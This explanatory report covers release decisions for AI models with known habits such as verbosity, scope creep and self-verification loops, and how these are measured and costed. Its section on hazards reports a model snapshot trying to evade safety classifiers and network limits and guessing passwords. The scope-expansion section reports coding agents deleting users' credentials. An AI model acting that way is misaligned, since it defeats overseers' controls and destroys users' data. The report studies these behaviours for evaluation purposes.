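# When to Deploy a Capable AI Model With Known Behavioural Tendencies

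## What it means to release a model with a known tendency

In April 2026, Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4.7 and told customers that it would produce more output tokens than its predecessor (tokens are the word fragments that models write and vendors charge for). A week later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company wrote that the model "tends to be quite verbose", which helps it on hard problems but also uses more tokens.

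Developers routinely have to decide whether a known tendency is a reason to delay a release. The new model typically beats its predecessor at most of what the developer measured, but it also repeatedly does something nobody asked for. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* points to a separate guide for each recent Claude model, and the guides for Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 all deal with response length.

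### Tendencies, gaps, bugs and hazards

A behavioural tendency is a way of acting that a model shows repeatedly, across tasks, without anyone asking for it. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews stock phrases and sycophancy (agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant). It counts a pattern as a tic only if it appears repeatedly in comparable contexts or recurs within one long conversation, and it does not treat frequency alone as sufficient. A technical term may need repeating, and reassurance may suit someone who has just disclosed something personal. Calling a pattern a bad habit is therefore partly a judgement about what the task needed.

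A missing capability differs from a tendency because no prompt can bring it out. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, outputs only text, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so a customer cannot get a spoken answer by asking for one. In contrast, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that a short instruction to be concise is effective at shortening the model's long answers. As a rough test, inferred from the documentation and not a published criterion, a behaviour is probably a tendency if an instruction changes it.

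Bugs are in the software around the model. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its coding tool, to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The code instead cleared it on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users saw forgetfulness and repetition, which from the outside look the same as a bad behavioural tendency. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April by releasing a new version of Claude Code without replacing the model.

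A safety hazard matters even when it is rare. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found it trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. One early snapshot (a version saved partway through training) guessed common passwords after a service had accidentally logged it out. Such attempts are too rare to call a habit, but one that succeeded could do more damage than a great many padded answers.

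### Three forms of overelaboration

Overelaboration means producing more text, code, steps or checks than the task needs. It can take the form of long answers, scope expansion or self-verification loops, and Anthropic's documents describe all three in Opus 5.

Long answers are the most familiar form. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) defines "too long" as longer than the minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, one word is enough, and any disclaimer or background after it is excess. The definition works well for questions like that one, but less well where people disagree about the minimum. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped prompts on which their reviewers kept disagreeing. In Opus 5, the extra length appears in chat replies, in its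 running commentary during long tasks, and in the reports it writes to disk. Code can also be longer than it needs to be. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own earlier work, tracks redundant and duplicated code because a program can keep passing its tests while becoming harder to extend.

Scope expansion means adding work that nobody requested. *Adversarial Review* (2026) gives an example from a task to add one argument to a file writer in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A model working in a single pass wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. A set-up in which a reviewer agent and a critic agent argued over the work produced a 32-line patch. The reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, which was a sensible question but not part of the task. The critic did not reject it as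 out of scope, the main agent added a new method and removed an existing variable, and the patch failed.

Extra work becomes hazardous when it goes beyond what the user has authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) defines an overeager action as one outside the authorised set that either changes the environment or reads from a sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys. In its leading example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up five files, of which two are rubbish and one is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the credentials. Unlike an unrequested helper function, which takes the user some extra time to read, this deletion can't be undone by reviewing the agent's work.

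A model in a self-verification loop keeps checking its work instead of finishing it. The best-documented case comes from the pre-release testing of Opus 5. Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign from end to end and deliver 30 designs that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a near-identical related protein. Claude Mythos 5, another of the company's models, delivered all 30, ranked and audited. An early snapshot of Opus 5 got stuck in verification in both of its runs, which used different settings. One run ended with 17 unranked designs after the model gave up partway on distinguishing the two proteins. The other delivered nothing and went silent for its last eight hours.

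Here a tendency limited the model as a missing capability would, which makes the rough test above harder to apply. Anthropic cited these runs among its reasons for judging that Opus 5 stays below its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Two runs on an early snapshot are weak evidence, and the company notes that it has not repeated them at scale. But they fit what its staff reported from pilot use (real work done with a model before general release), where the model rechecked answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort levels. Outside testers also complained of the opposite problem, saying that the model investigated some requests too little or left them unfinished.

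### Where the habit comes from

Part of the explanation is how developers train models to be helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like detail, and detailed answers are mostly longer, the reward model can learn to reward length instead of detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the answers raters chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected.

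*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that gains in reward came mostly from longer output. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brings over models without it, so much of that improvement may not reflect better quality. The study is three years old, though, and how strong the effect of length is in a 2026 model is an open question.

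Collecting more comparisons does not necessarily help. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*, many different reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, however large the set, so a superficial feature such as length can be indistinguishable from one that matters. When they penalised length in an experiment with a small model, its answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

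Rewarding length can also be appropriate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether human preference is independent of length. People often rate fuller answers higher for summaries and open-ended questions, and some users ask for them.

The evidence on unneeded reasoning and checking is thinner. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chiang and Lee gave models questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models trained with RLHF calculated anyway, and often introduced errors by doing so. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred long answers even when the long answer was wrong and a short one was right. Training that relied on such a judge would reward models for showing unneeded work. Something like this may have produced the loops in Opus 5, but that is a guess. The habit may also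 survive because developers have a reason to keep longer thinking, which in Anthropic's experience generally gives better output.

### Who decides, and with what controls

The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. The adopter, a company or an individual, decides whether to use it for a particular task. A model that was reasonable to release can still be a poor choice for that task. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than its predecessor on an internal coding evaluation, but the model worked alone from a single prompt in that test. The company warned that results might differ in interactive coding and advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

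Release is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's staff and outside pilot users worked with snapshots of Opus 5 before the public had access. In April 2026 the company kept Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time, in limited release because of cybersecurity risks, while it made Opus 4.7 generally available through its own products and three cloud providers. Each wider release adds users who know less about the model, from staff who can talk to the team that trained it to members of the public who may never read the documentation.

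The main document of that kind is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits and explains why it released the model. Adopters who want to know a model's habits should read the whole card, because relevant findings can appear in unexpected sections. For example, the finding that Opus 5 over-engineers code and puts too much weight on marginal changes appears in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

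Two controls matter most after release. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before it receives the user's request. The developer writes one for its own products, and adopters who build on the model can write theirs. Anthropic tried to make Opus 4.7 less verbose partly by adding a line to a system prompt, but withdrew the line after four days because coding quality had suffered. An effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before and while it answers. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and describes them as a signal to the model rather than a strict budget. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that in Claude Code the level also governs how many files the model reads and how much it verifies.

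The controls work better on some forms of overelaboration than others. Lowering the effort setting on Opus 5 reduces its thinking but does not reliably shorten the visible reply, so Anthropic tells adopters to ask for brevity in the prompt and to spell out the scope of narrow tasks. Adopters can also make overelaboration worse without noticing, for example by leaving in an instruction such as "double-check your answer" that was written for an older model. This adds to the checks Opus 5 already makes, and Anthropic reports that removing explicit verification instructions saves tokens with no loss of quality. The surrounding software affects scope at least as much. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in several agent products, and the share of runs with an overeager action was 1.1% in one and 27.7% in another.

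### Four options at release

We know of no general published standard for the release decision. In practice, developers can hold the model back, restrict it, release it with a mitigation, or release it as it is. We inferred these four options, and the questions that follow, from what developers do.

A developer that holds a model back keeps training it. This happens on a small scale in every project. Anthropic's staff complained of a condescending tone in Opus 5, especially in earlier snapshots, which Anthropic never released to the public. Some of that tone remained, since Anthropic's automated audit also found a slightly more condescending manner.

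Restriction limits who may use the model, or for what. Mythos Preview is the clear example, though the concern there was a dangerous capability rather than a behavioural tendency. Restriction would be an odd choice for verbosity, because the remaining users would find it just as annoying. Restriction makes more sense when the developer cannot yet tell how a tendency will affect real work.

Release with mitigation covers any measure the developer adds to reduce the problem. These measures can differ greatly in weight. Opus 4.7 shipped with automatic blocks on high-risk cybersecurity requests and, in Claude Code, with the prompt line against long answers. Release as is leaves the tendency in place and, at best, documents it. Opus 5 comes close to this for adopters who build on it directly. Its replies are long by default, and a guide gives wording for requesting short ones, which helps only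 the adopters who read it.

How much a known tendency should count against release depends largely on whether users can undo its effects and whether anyone notices in time. It also depends on whether a prompt or setting can change the tendency without damaging something else, how much of the expected work it affects, and what people would use instead. Verbosity is a fairly minor problem by these criteria. Readers see it at once and can skip it, a prompt usually reduces it, and customers who disliked it in Opus 4.7 could stay with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic still lists among its supported models. An agent that deletes credentials does damage the user can't undo, and it isn't obvious that any gain in productivity makes up for that. The self-verification loop is harder to judge. It is harmless in itself but ruins the task, and on a 24-hour run it may be noticed only when the time has gone. That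 is a strong reason for an adopter not to leave the model unattended overnight, but a much weaker reason for a developer not to release it.

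## How overelaborate output is measured

A developer needs to know how large a tendency is to weigh it against a model's benefits. To measure overelaboration, researchers need to compare the output with something else, such as a short reference answer, a rater's judgement, or the same code with one piece removed. Word count alone isn't enough, because a long answer may contain nothing unnecessary.

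### Excess length on simple questions

YapBench, a benchmark that Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, uses only prompts that need only a short answer. Its first version has 304 prompts, all in English. Sixty contain almost no information, such as a row of dots, "help" or "42". Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

Each prompt comes with a baseline, which is the minimal sufficient answer. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell". For a meaningless prompt it is usually a short request for clarification, and for a coding prompt it is exactly one line. The excess is then a subtraction. If L is the length of the model's reply in characters and B is the length of the baseline:

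YapScore = max(0, L − B)

In one worked example, the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius. The baseline is "0", which is one character. A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure, the standard pressure and a note about impurities has 147 characters and scores 146. A reply shorter than the baseline scores zero. Borisov and colleagues count characters because different models divide text into tokens differently. They leave out formatting symbols and any hidden reasoning that the provider reports separately.

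A model's YapIndex is the average of its median YapScore in each of the three categories, weighted equally. Using medians stops a few very long replies from dominating the score.

The test covered 76 models, and each prompt was sent on its own, without a system prompt. The YapIndex ran from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. The table gives the median number of excess characters for five of the models.

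| Model | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The category results are more informative than the index. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of all 76 models on single-fact questions, but it typically added 272.5 characters when the prompt was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash, given only "42", wrote about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 426 to 215, and Qwen Plus rose from 267 to 800. Newer models were slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

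The published results cover models available by the end of 2025, so they don't include Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. YapBench has no prompts that need a long answer, so a model that was curt about everything would look ideal. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such prompts as a control. Because the benchmark scores single replies, it also wouldn't measure Opus 5's running commentary or the reports that Opus 5 writes to disk.

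### How often a pattern appears, and how often it is unnecessary

Most longer tasks have no single minimal answer. An alternative is to pick one habit, such as ending with a summary, and count it. Wu and colleagues propose two rates for this. Incidence is the share of responses that contain the pattern. Unwarranted incidence is the share in which the pattern appears and a rater judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. Both have the same denominator:

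incidence = responses with the pattern ÷ all eligible responses

unwarranted incidence = responses with an unnecessary use of the pattern ÷ all eligible responses

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses and 400 of them end with a summary. Raters judge 150 of those summaries unwarranted, perhaps because the responses were only three sentences long. The incidence is 0.40 (400/1,000) and the unwarranted incidence is 0.15 (150/1,000).

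Only the unwarranted incidence, 0.15, is evidence of a fault. The overall incidence, 0.40, also includes 250 summaries that suited the response, and training the model to drop those would make it worse. The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model, which mostly writes long reports, adds summaries to 600 of its 1,000 responses, and raters object to 50 of them. Its overall incidence is higher than the first model's, at 0.60, but its unwarranted incidence is lower, at 0.05.

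Unwarranted incidence has the drawback of requiring judgement. Software can find most closing summaries, but someone has to decide whether each one helped. Wu and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of appropriate use as well as errors, hiding which model wrote each response where possible, and reporting how far the raters agree. They also recommend finding candidate patterns in one set of responses and counting them in another. Otherwise, a pattern noticed because it happened to be frequent in one sample will look more common than it is. The results should also include response length, since longer responses have more room for any pattern to appear.

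A response with three needless summaries counts once under either rate, so a developer that cares about repetition within a response needs a separate count, such as occurrences per thousand words. The rates also apply only to the language and type of task in the sample. Wu and colleagues propose this protocol but have not tried it on new data. Their review found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

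### Scores from automated audits

Developers can get numbers faster by automating the whole test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the automated behavioural audit that the company runs on its models as a suite of thousands of simulated scenarios. The audit scores sycophancy, among other habits. Sycophancy is a different fault from overelaboration, although unearned praise and reassurance also make answers longer. The same reasoning applies to an audit score for any habit.

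Wu and colleagues report that the system card for Opus 5.5 defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. The audit scores it from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Across about 4,000 investigations of each model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

The average score of 1.60 combines how often the behaviour happens with how bad it is, so it shouldn't be read as a frequency. The average would be 1.60 if 2,400 of the 4,000 investigations scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or if about 267 scored 10 and the rest scored 1. The first model would be faintly flattering in 60% of investigations, while the second would be grossly sycophantic in about one in 15 and otherwise fine. A developer would probably want to treat them differently.

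The scenarios are also not a sample of daily use. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts their number at roughly 2,000, which would mean each ran about twice per model. Anthropic says its wider alignment testing now includes impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Tests like these help show what a model does under strain, but they do not measure how often it flatters someone who wants help with a cover letter.

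An audit is better suited to comparing models, if they face the same scenarios and scoring. Even then, a difference of 0.17 is small on this scale. Wu and colleagues reproduce the two averages without confidence intervals and don't claim that the difference is statistically significant. A good overall result also doesn't show that a model has no bad habits. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and Opus 5 still wrote long replies and had a habit of rechecking.

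Experience from real use can fill part of the gap. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic found concerning behaviour in simulated environments from every model it tested, but it was somewhat reassured that the models had already been in use for some time. A release candidate has no such record beyond any pilot use the developer has arranged.

### What agents change, add and repeat

With a coding agent, the changes it makes to the code usually matter more than the length of its messages. The simplest measure compares the size of its patch with the size of a known minimal fix or a human developer's patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), a study at Microsoft, shows that size can mislead here too.

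Goel and colleagues collected 7,660 patches that had passed their tasks' tests, written by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Most were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, and the rest were for DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages. The researchers split each patch into blocks of adjoining changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They marked a block as needed if any test failed without it, and as unneeded otherwise. A patch's score is the share of its blocks that are needed, so a patch with ten blocks, one of them unneeded, would score 0.9. They scored the human developers' patches in the same way.

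On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation. On code blocks alone, the models' patches scored 0.887 on average and the developers' patches 0.864, so about 11% of the code blocks in a typical model patch were unneeded. On DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were code, but the models again scored about the same as the developers (0.797 against 0.785).

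Goel and colleagues count all test edits as extra, because SWE-bench grading resets the test files and so can't show whether the edits were needed. Many of them were useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' new tests caught 68%, compared with 46% for the existing regression tests in the same files. Unrequested tests are strictly scope expansion, but many reviewers would welcome them. As with closing summaries, the count alone doesn't show how many were unwelcome.

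Whether agents write more unneeded code than people do is still unclear. Judged by the task tests alone, 33% of all the developers' code blocks are unneeded, probably more because of gaps in the tests than because of the developers. Goel and colleagues tried a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. This cut the developers' figure to 3%, and the agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than the developers to 4.5 points worse. But the check favours the developers almost by construction, because their patch is the standard.

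The differences between models are more informative for a release decision. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. A developer that looked only at the share of tasks solved would miss this difference. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed further, 89% changed what the program does, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the tested ones, so a reviewer can't skip them.

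The study has important gaps. It covers only successful patches, a language model wrote the behavioural probes, and no human reviewers have confirmed that they would remove the code blocks it counts as unneeded. Asking the models themselves is not a good substitute. When Goel and colleagues told each model to justify every part of its patch and drop what it couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of those blocks.

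Measuring unrequested steps requires a record of what the user asked for or allowed. Qu and colleagues' rate of overeager actions relies on such a record, but it doesn't count harmless extras. Wu and colleagues describe a user's account in which a preview of DeepSeek V4, given a narrow request to extract rules from some documents, produced an elaborate plan that included rules not in the documents. The model expanded the scope of the request but took no unauthorised action that could be counted.

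Repeated checks are easy to count only when they are identical. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi published a measure of repeated tool calls in its MiMo-V2.6 models. It counts a repetition when a single response contains two calls to the same tool with the same arguments. The rates varied with the software around the model. Wu and colleagues point out that the measure misses a call that the model repeats in a later turn or with a slightly different argument. It would probably miss most of a self-verification loop like the one in Opus 5.

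A better measure might start from when the work is finished. Goel and colleagues looked for the first point at which all of an agent's own tests passed. They graded 3,031 cases in which the agent kept editing after that point, and in 97.3% of them the earlier version already solved the task. They were investigating whether stopping early would remove unneeded code, and it hardly did. But one could similarly count the checks an agent ran after its work was already correct, and how many of those found a fault. The second count matters because a late check that catches a real error is not overelaboration.

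### Judges that prefer longer answers

In many evaluations, a person or a language model chooses the better of two answers. The preference for length that distorts training can also distort these choices. A release candidate that is wordier than its predecessor may therefore score higher because of that fault.

The best-known attempt to deal with this is AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. They used a regression to estimate how much of the judge's preference was associated with the difference in length, and removed that part. The adjusted score estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. According to Borisov and colleagues, padding an answer had less effect on the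 adjusted score, and the results agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. That agreement is encouraging, but people's votes may favour length too.

Later work has questioned whether evaluations should simply remove the effect of length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates an answer's appeal from the amount of information in it, and argues that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Its alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers with reference answers of similar length, which leaves less length bias to correct afterwards.

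In 2025, Ghafari and colleagues proposed ConCISE, a measure that doesn't need a reference answer. Language models shorten the answer in several ways, and a judge model checks whether the meaning is preserved. If much of the text can be cut without losing meaning, the answer counts as redundant. Borisov and colleagues object that this method starts from the model's own answer rather than from what the user needed. A tightly written reply to three questions could therefore score well even if the user asked only one.

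A length-controlled win rate estimates which model would win if both wrote equally long answers, but users receive the answers at their actual length. A developer that relies on this rate when deciding whether to release a model still needs a separate measure of how much unnecessary text the model produces.

Human raters may also like output that doesn't serve them. Wu and colleagues summarise experiments with 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Advice that validated what participants had done made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. The experiments show why a preference vote is not enough, but they concern sycophancy, so they don't show that people overrate long answers in the same way. Wu and colleagues suggest rating readability, relevance and faithfulness to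 the content separately, and testing whether people understood what they read.

### Short answers that are hard to read

Cutting words does not always save the reader effort. An engineer who built the system may immediately understand the nine-word answer "Race in cache invalidation; gate writes on the lease", but a new colleague may need ten minutes and a second question. A longer answer that explained the terms would be quicker for the colleague to use, but it would score worse on every measure based on length.

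Some users have complained of this in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. The clearest complaint in Wu and colleagues' review is a Hacker News post from 22 September, whose author found Astra's wording denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. The author guessed that the model was saving tokens. If so, Astra's output would have scored better on word count even though this reader found it harder to read.

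The post is weak evidence because it gives one person's impression without full prompts or outputs, so nobody can check it or tell how many users would agree. Other accounts are mixed. A Chinese reviewer found that Astra cut unnecessary description from fiction when given extra writing instructions, but repeated itself in a popular-science piece of about 2,000 characters written without them. A YouTube reviewer with early access praised its prose. This evidence doesn't establish that Astra is generally terse or hard to read.

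Similar complaints about other models make the problem more credible. Users of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash criticised its coined expressions and convoluted sentences, though one who complained also praised its work on several technical tasks. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it responded to feedback about opaque phrasing and jargon, and said that the model now puts its main point earlier. This suggests Anthropic had heard the complaint often enough to act on it, though we can't tell from this how common the problem was.

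Measuring reading effort directly means giving a model's answers to the kind of people who will use them, timing how long they take to act on what they read, and checking whether they understood it. This is slower than counting words, and the result depends on who the readers are. But a developer that has shortened its model's answers by 30% has no other good way to find out whether this saves users time.

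## Weighing productivity gains against the costs

Whether a model with overelaborate output still saves time depends on what people have to do with that output. Copying one command out of a long reply takes a few extra seconds, but checking 800 lines of code where 200 would have been enough could take an extra hour and a half.

### What the extra output costs

Extra output adds to the token bill and keeps people waiting while the model writes. The wait matters much more to a user who needs the answer before taking the next step than to one who can work on something else. Fortune reported that some developers in a 2025 trial of AI coding tools lost time writing prompts or waiting for results.

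The larger burden is usually reading and review. Reviewing is slower than reading because the reviewer has to check the answer well enough to take responsibility for it. Goel and colleagues found that unneeded code often changes what the program does, so a code reviewer can't skip it the way a reader can often skip padding in prose.

Developers also lose time to rework. Unrequested additions can break something, as the extra method in the Astropy patch did, and even harmless ones may not belong in the project. Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, told Fortune that most of the developers spent a lot of time cleaning up code from AI tools, including output they found generally useful.

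Misplaced trust is harder to see, because a person who trusts a wrong answer doesn't notice losing anything at the time.

### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the length of an explanation affects how much people trust the answer. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 for one group and PaLM2 for the other. A third group saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

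The explanations came in nine versions, with three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") at three lengths. The models wrote the long versions when the prompt didn't mention length, and the median was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short versions, the researchers told the models to use as few words as possible, and the median was 24 to 34 words. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words.

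People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short ones against none. The researchers treat anything above 10 as strong evidence.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference. The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, scored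 between 0.75 and 0.78. It contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. They also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. The models are old, and none of the explanations was long by the standards of a 2026 coding agent. A programmer who can run tests also has better evidence than a layperson looking at an exam question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that length within an ordinary range raises trust among people who can't check the answer, but we can't infer from it how an engineer would react to an 800-line patch.

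### A formula for the net gain

An adopter can set these costs against the time a model saves with a simple sum. No published standard gives this formula. It is a reconstruction from the kinds of cost that field studies measure:

net gain = T − I − R − (p × D)

T is the time the person would need to produce the work without the model. I is the time spent instructing the model, including any waiting during which the person can't do something else. R is the time spent reading or reviewing the output. The last term is the expected time spent redoing failed work, where p is the chance that someone has to redo it and D is how long that takes.

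These two cases are illustrative, and their numbers are assumptions. In the first, a person needs prose that would take 60 minutes to write unaided. Instructing the model takes 15 minutes. The model writes 1,200 words, of which 900 are unnecessary, and the person reads 200 words a minute. In the second, a programmer needs a code change that would take 240 minutes unaided. Instructing the model takes 30 minutes. The model writes 800 lines, of which 600 are unnecessary, and the programmer reviews 400 lines an hour. The chance of having to redo the work by hand is 15% for the prose and 10% for the code.

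| Minutes | Prose, 1,200 words | Prose, 300 words | Code, 800 lines | Code, 200 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time without the model (T) | 60 | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Instructing (I) | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Reading or reviewing (R) | 6 | 1.5 | 120 | 30 |
| Expected redoing (p × D) | 9 | 9 | 24 | 24 |
| Net gain | 30 | 34.5 | 66 | 156 |

Three quarters of the output is unnecessary in both cases, but the padding reduces the time saved by only 4.5 minutes (13%) for the prose, compared with 90 minutes (58%) for the code. The difference arises because people review code slowly relative to how long they take to write it. With these numbers, the model would stop saving time on the code once the patch reached 1,240 lines, and on the prose once it reached 7,200 words.

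In both cases, using the padded model is still better than working unaided. A developer that held it back for this fault alone would deprive users with no other model of a saving of 30 minutes on one task and 66 on the other. For users who already have another model, the padded model should be compared with that one. Suppose an older model writes the 200-line patch but fails twice as often, so that p is 20%. Its net gain is 132 minutes, twice that of the newer model.

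The cost of tokens barely affects these results if only the tokens in the answer are billed. List prices vary by model, so suppose that output costs $25 per million tokens and a person's time costs $60 an hour. The 1,200 words are about 1,600 tokens, which cost 4 cents. At around ten tokens a line, the 800 lines of code are about 8,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents. The 600 unnecessary lines account for 15 cents of that, while reviewing them takes $90 of someone's time.

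Coding agents also use tokens to read files, reason and repeat checks, so their real bills are much larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that month. The spending was therefore about $19 per pull request, or 19 minutes at the assumed wage, which would cut the net gain in the code case from 66 minutes to 47. The figure is rough because it includes everything the developers used Claude Code for, but it shows that a self-verification loop could become expensive even if it adds no code to review.

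### Two ways to get the sum wrong

The first term of the formula, T, is easy to inflate. It should be the time needed to write the 200 lines the programmer wanted, since nobody would have written the other 600 by hand. If a team instead estimated the time for all 800 lines at the same pace, T would be 960 minutes. The formula would then count the padding as productivity and show a gain of more than 700 minutes.

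Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a similar problem in its estimates of the engineering effort behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of the code might have been too expensive to reproduce without AI, so comparing the actual time with the time it would have taken by hand overstates the gain.

People's own estimates have the same weakness. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI tools. The median worker reported working three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected a gap, because AI help leads people to take on tasks that weren't worth the time before, such as a researcher quickly building an interactive dashboard that doesn't matter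 much to the project. The value figures may be too high as well. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of its measures. It found public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The other error is to count only the failures that people notice when estimating p, the chance of having to redo the work. Misplaced trust then makes a model look better. Suppose readers of the 1,200-word text catch only half of the cases that need redoing. The measured value of p falls from 15% to 7.5%, and the apparent net gain rises from 30 minutes to 34.5. Removing all 900 unnecessary words would also add 4.5 minutes, but this increase comes entirely from missed errors. An adopter therefore needs to check a sample of accepted work to estimate p properly.

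The table also assumes that padding doesn't make failure more likely. If the 600 extra lines raised the chance of redoing the code from 10% to 20%, the net gain would fall by another 24 minutes, to 42.

### More code, but not many more releases

If people have to review what models write, output should rise most at the writing stage and less at later stages that depend on people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, and compared what each did next.

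The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files under supervision, and autonomous agents work alone and return a pull request. For developers who had adopted all three, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. Lines of code rose the most, to 17.3 times the earlier level. These averages suggest that each commit contained about six times as many lines as before, though the data don't measure how many of those lines were unnecessary.

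Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as review. If the earlier stage grows by a factor A and the later effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the earlier output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

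If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Extra code soon stops helping because people don't have time to deal with it.

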